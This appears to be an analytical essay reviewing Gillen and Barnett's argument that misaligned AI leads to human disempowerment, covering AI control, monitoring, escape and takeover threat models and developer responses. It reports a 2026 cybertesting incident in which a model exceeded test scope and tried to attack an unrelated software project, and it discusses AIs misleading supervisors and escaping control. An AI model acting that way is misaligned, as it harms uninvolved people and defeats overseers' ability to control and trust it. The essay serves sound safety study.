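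A real incident in July 2026 raises the same question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these runs, it tried to attack an unrelated software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

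AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. This resembles a false belief preventing a constraint from applying, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behavior in models from other companies.

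Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had reached a similar verdict on four other break-ins, in which the company's models believed they were in a simulation but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

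This kind of recklessness still counts as misalignment under Gillen and Barnett's definition, which covers missing constraints as well as wrong goals. It supports their claim that training often fails to instil constraints that hold under pressure. But the models in these break-ins were trying to finish the tests people had set them, and a model with an entirely different goal would have had little reason to try so hard.

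## Could people safely use such an AI, and would failure be catastrophic?

A company could still try to get useful work out of a misaligned AI with safeguards in place. Gillen and Barnett call a misaligned AI controlled if it can't cause bad outcomes and people can still direct it to complete hard tasks. They doubt that anyone could do both with a powerful AI, because a cautious company would get too little help from it and a less cautious one would be in great danger.

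### Supervision and usefulness

Plans to control AI assume that training on research will make an AI do useful research. But a misaligned AI that thinks about long-term consequences would do good work only when that served its own goals. Overseers could train it to reproduce results that humans have already found. If the AI couldn't tell which questions had been solved, it would have a reason to answer all of them properly. Gillen and Barnett accept that this might work when there is a final answer to check, such as a proof or an algorithm for a well-defined task. They think it would work much less well for choosing what to study next, because a poor choice can look reasonable until the results come in, and even then nobody may know whether another choice would have been better.

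The plans also assume that the AI would find it much harder to escape or sabotage the project than to help. Gillen and Barnett expect escape to be "incredibly difficult", but they say much the same about curing cancer, and both tasks require working out how a complicated system behaves from limited evidence. They grant that close monitoring makes escape much harder while slowing research only a little. But in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, overseers would have years in which to make a mistake.

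Overseers could reduce the danger by following everything the AI does, but this limits how much time it can save them. If checking work takes a quarter of the time a person would have needed to do it, the same number of people can't work more than four times faster, however quick the AI is. To get the thirtyfold speed-up Gillen and Barnett have in mind, people could spend at most two minutes checking work that would have taken a person an hour.

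Other AI systems could do some of the checking. Gillen and Barnett think this would help somewhat but not change their overall conclusion, since a weak AI may not understand the work and a powerful one may be misaligned too. They suspect their real disagreement with supporters of AI monitoring is about how intelligent and general an AI has to be to do hard tasks. If a fairly limited AI could do them, weak monitors would have a much better chance of understanding its work.

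### The four-hour research assistant

Gillen and Barnett test the trade-off on an AI that sounds safe. It very quickly does work that would take a human four hours, reports to a researcher and waits for its next task. They suppose alignment researchers use it to work 30 times faster, making a year's progress in less than two weeks.

A researcher who works 12 hours a day would then have to get through 360 hours' worth of work in that time, or 90 four-hour tasks. That leaves eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task.

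The arithmetic is correct whatever the length of the working day, since four hours divided by 30 is eight minutes. Longer tasks don't help, because an eight-hour task would get 16 minutes but there would be twice as much to understand. More supervisors would help, but to spend an hour on every task, the field would need seven and a half times as many, all able to follow new research. One supervisor could also spend an hour on each of 12 tasks a day if a computer could reliably check the other 78.

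A smaller speed-up would make supervision easier too. At four times the normal speed, a researcher would have an hour for each task, and four years of progress in one year would still be valuable. Gillen and Barnett want more because they think alignment researchers have to finish before a less careful group deploys a misaligned AI. Their figure of 30 therefore comes from the race between developers as well as the difficulty of the science.

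The assistant also needs a memory. If its makers reset it after each task, Gillen and Barnett expect it to spend the next four hours catching up, like a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for an afternoon. If it remembers what it learned, it can build up skills and plan over many tasks, so it is no longer really limited to four hours. Some work also can't be cut into short pieces. A supervisor who sees the first third of a 12-hour proof may be unable to tell whether it is making progress.

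This part of the example is less convincing than the arithmetic. An AI can read much faster than a person, so it might catch up from written notes in a small fraction of its four hours, and its supervisors could read the notes too. But some skills are hard to write down, and the supervisors would have to read the notes in the same eight minutes.

### Results that are easy to check

Scientists already find that checking can fall behind. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. Supervisors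 who suspected their AI of trying to mislead them would need to check more carefully and fall further behind.

Mathematics is the main exception. Nobody had to read every line of the Riemann proof, because a computer could check it. But a program can't check in the same way whether a line of research is worth pursuing or a new drug is safe. Gillen and Barnett expect alignment research to combine new mathematics with experiments and large-scale engineering, so computers could take over only part of the checking.

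### How far transparency has come

Supervisors could learn much more in eight minutes if they could see what the AI was thinking. Gillen and Barnett call the difficulty of understanding a powerful AI's thoughts a core part of their argument, and say that control would be a lot easier if the AI were fully transparent. They didn't expect full transparency without significant advances or luck. Asking the AI to explain itself is not enough, because nobody knows how to train it to explain honestly, and the skills of a good teacher are also useful for misleading people.

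Anthropic has made some progress since then. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher there, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team was shifting towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

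Gillen and Barnett were right that full transparency would be hard to achieve, but they may have underestimated how useful partial transparency could be. A monitor that sometimes detects a harmful plan gives supervisors information they couldn't get from the finished work. But they couldn't use it to confirm that an AI has the intended goals, which they would need to know before trusting it with a long project.

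In the retrospective comment, Gillen writes that control has become a popular area of research but "still looks like largely a waste of time to me". Gillen adds that it is unclear whether or where the argument went wrong. The four-hour example is too narrow to support such a strong verdict. It shows that people can't understand everything an AI does while working 30 times faster, but control methods could still make weaker systems safer or catch a misaligned one early. Gillen and Barnett themselves advised companies that build misaligned AI to use as many layers of security as they can think of.

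### Why would unintended goals be so harmful?

Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI that escaped control with the wrong goals would have two reasons to take power away from people, even if it did not hate them or want to hurt them. The first is that energy, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, which other researchers call instrumental convergence, and people want these things too. The second is that people may try to shut the AI down.

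In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one writer objects that social scientists' models of war rarely predict that fighting is the norm, even between parties with different aims and unequal power. War is destructive, so both sides usually do better by making a deal. This is a good reason not to treat conflicting goals as proof that there will be a fight. However, in these models war can still break out when power is shifting quickly, because the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's deal. Gillen and Barnett expect an escaped AI to do research on improving itself, which could shift power very quickly. Peace might not help people much, since a far stronger party can demand nearly everything. Gillen and Barnett also mention trade with some groups of people as one way an AI might gain power.

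An AI with modest aims, such as solving one problem and then doing nothing else, might have no use for so much power. Gillen and Barnett reply that developers can't choose how ambitious a trained AI's goals will be, and that a project like curing cancer already requires considerable ambition. They also expect the AI's goals to have many parts. Even if most parts were satisfied when the project ended, one unsatisfied part could keep the AI acting.

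The last point is the strongest. A difficult project doesn't by itself require limitless ambition, and many Manhattan Project scientists returned to their universities after the war. But developers who rely on modest aims need every part of the AI's goals to be modest, and behavioral training gives them no direct way to check this. The reply is weaker against the kind of AI that mattmacdermott described, which pursues outcomes only within its current task, because such an AI might have no lasting goals.

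Gillen and Barnett give examples of where unintended goals might lead. An AI trained to cure cancer might come to value knowledge for its own sake, because much of its training rewarded discovery. Once free, it might build enormous instruments to study the light of particular stars. Another AI might want a world full of "beauty" or "politeness", but its concepts of these, though similar to human ones in ordinary cases, would differ greatly in extreme ones.

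### How a small error becomes a large one

Not every error in an AI's goals would be a disaster. Gillen and Barnett worry about errors that lead to extremal Goodhart, in which maximizing a slightly wrong measure of success gives very bad results. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them to control an economy.

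A measure that is slightly wrong everywhere does limited harm. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x is for people and V(x) how good it is according to the AI's goal, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The AI chooses the outcome a that makes V as large as possible, while people would have chosen b, which makes U as large as possible. Then:

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI prefers a. People therefore lose at most 2ε compared with the best outcome, which is very little if ε is small.

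The danger comes from goals that leave out something people value. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 units of land, and people score each plan for it by multiplying the amount used for computers by the amount used for farms. The best division is 50 each, which scores 2,500. During training, the farms always keep their 50 units, and the AI decides only how much of the rest to use for computers. An AI that cares only about computers will rank every plan as people do. If it later gains control of all the land, it will use all 100 units for computers, and the score will be zero.

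The result also depends on how far the AI pursues its goal. If it stopped at 60 units of computers, 40 would be left for farms and the score would be 2,400, close to the best possible. So an AI that pursued its goals only weakly, or that people could still stop, might do little damage even with a badly flawed goal. Gillen and Barnett's argument requires a powerful AI to pursue its goals much further than it did in training, though they don't assume it would do so perfectly.

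### Could people survive?

The catastrophe Gillen and Barnett expect might not include human extinction. They say in a footnote that an AI that took power might keep humans alive, because training might have given it some motive connected with human survival.

A participant in an online discussion of MIRI's case for extinction estimated that humans spend at least a billionth of their resources, or about $100,000 a year, on helping monkeys, and suggested that the same fraction of an AI's resources might be enough to prevent human extinction. The participant guessed a 40 percent chance that an AI that took over would care about people at least that much, and thought extinction less likely than not overall. But large numbers of people might still die in the takeover, and the survivors would have little say in what came next. Another participant replied that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would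 not have chosen to become today's wolves and dogs.

This weakens the case for extinction more than the case for catastrophe. It also makes the outcome depend on small details of the AI's motives, which Gillen and Barnett think developers can't control.

Gillen and Barnett are vaguer about how an AI would defeat humanity. They suggest that it could copy itself, improve its own abilities and gain influence over people. They also tell one possible story of a takeover, but say such stories are too specific to be accurate. Much would depend on how well people could defend themselves by then, including with other AI systems.

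### The parody about dictators

*Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d'État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, a parody posted on 31 January 2024, borrows the report's title and applies its six steps to dictators of large countries. It argues that running a country's industries and army takes people who can pursue outcomes, and that these people keep meeting new situations and learning new skills. Fear makes them behave loyally without determining what they really want, and no ruler can watch them all. The parody concludes that a dictator will inevitably fall, so there should be few or no dictatorships at any time in history.

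There have been many. One commenter counted about 55 authoritarian leaders in 2015, 11 of whom were at least 69 and seemed likely to die of old age. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about dictators, it must be missing something.

Another commenter pointed out that Gillen and Barnett wrote "default", not "inevitable". But a dictator who dies of natural causes after 30 years in power is a problem for the weaker claim too. A better reply is that dictators don't have full control, because they have to share money and power with the people who run the army and other important institutions. If the comparison holds, humans might stay in office for a long time while AI systems took more and more of what they wanted.

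Several commenters discussed whether the subjects are strong enough to rebel. One argued that a human population is generally less intelligent than its individual members, whereas a population of superintelligent AIs would be smarter than any group of humans. Someone replied that the AIs might be only slightly smarter than people, and that dictators do control many subjects slightly smarter than themselves. Gillen and Barnett can't easily dismiss this reply, because they say a powerful AI need not be superintelligent. To rebut it, they would have to show that the AI could become much stronger after it escaped, or that it could coordinate better than a dictator's subjects.

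Humans would also have some advantages that dictators lack. One commenter noted that people can examine an AI's internal numbers and read its messages, but thought they would need other trustworthy AI systems to make sense of so much data. Another expected people to have useful experience by then from weaker AI systems that had tried to betray them and failed.

The parody shows that hidden motives and imperfect supervision are not enough to bring down a ruler, so the argument also needs a claim about how strong the AI would be compared with the people and machines guarding it. The parody doesn't show that powerful AI would be safe. One commenter put the chance of disaster at 90 percent, made up of a 50 percent chance that nobody would know how to control powerful AI in time and another 40 percent that competition, carelessness or malice would stop people from using a method that worked.

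### What the authors ask of developers

Gillen and Barnett finish with five requests:

1. Stop trying to build powerful AI by behavioral training.
2. If an AI tries to break out or get round its oversight, stop using it.
3. If an AI does research that humans don't understand, stop using it.
4. Use extremely thorough control schemes.
5. If an AI is able to defeat the control scheme, shut it down, even if it hasn't tried.

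Gillen and Barnett hoped that the second request would be easy to accept, and asked companies to decide in advance how and when they would stop. They allowed that researchers might study such an AI, with extreme care, to learn about misalignment. The fifth request is harder to carry out because developers need to know what an AI can do, and Gillen and Barnett expected such estimates to have a large margin of error. Taken literally, the third request would rule out much useful work, including long proofs that only a computer has fully checked.

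In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

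These measures partly meet the fourth request, since they give Anthropic more time to improve its safeguards and to examine a model before it helps build its successors. They fall far short of the first, because Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't give up behavioral training, and its smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it wasn't the kind of response the second request calls for. The pause on releases mainly protects against people who would misuse a model, which is a different danger from a model with goals of its own.

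A company that met all five requests would still have competitors. In 2024, Gillen and Barnett knew of no way to protect the world from a careless developer without a safe and aligned powerful AI, such as one that could find misaligned systems and shut them down. They said they would welcome being wrong. Barnett has since worked on an alternative. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Aaron Scher recommend that countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development (an "Off Switch"), and then agree to halt work on the most advanced systems.

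This plan revises the earlier statement by relying on governments instead of an aligned AI. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 report had also said that good outcomes were possible if people acted before a powerful misaligned AI existed, though this might take "impressive levels of global coordination". If a halt held, it would also remove the deadline that motivated the thirtyfold speed-up, and alignment researchers could use weaker AI systems at a pace their supervisors could follow.
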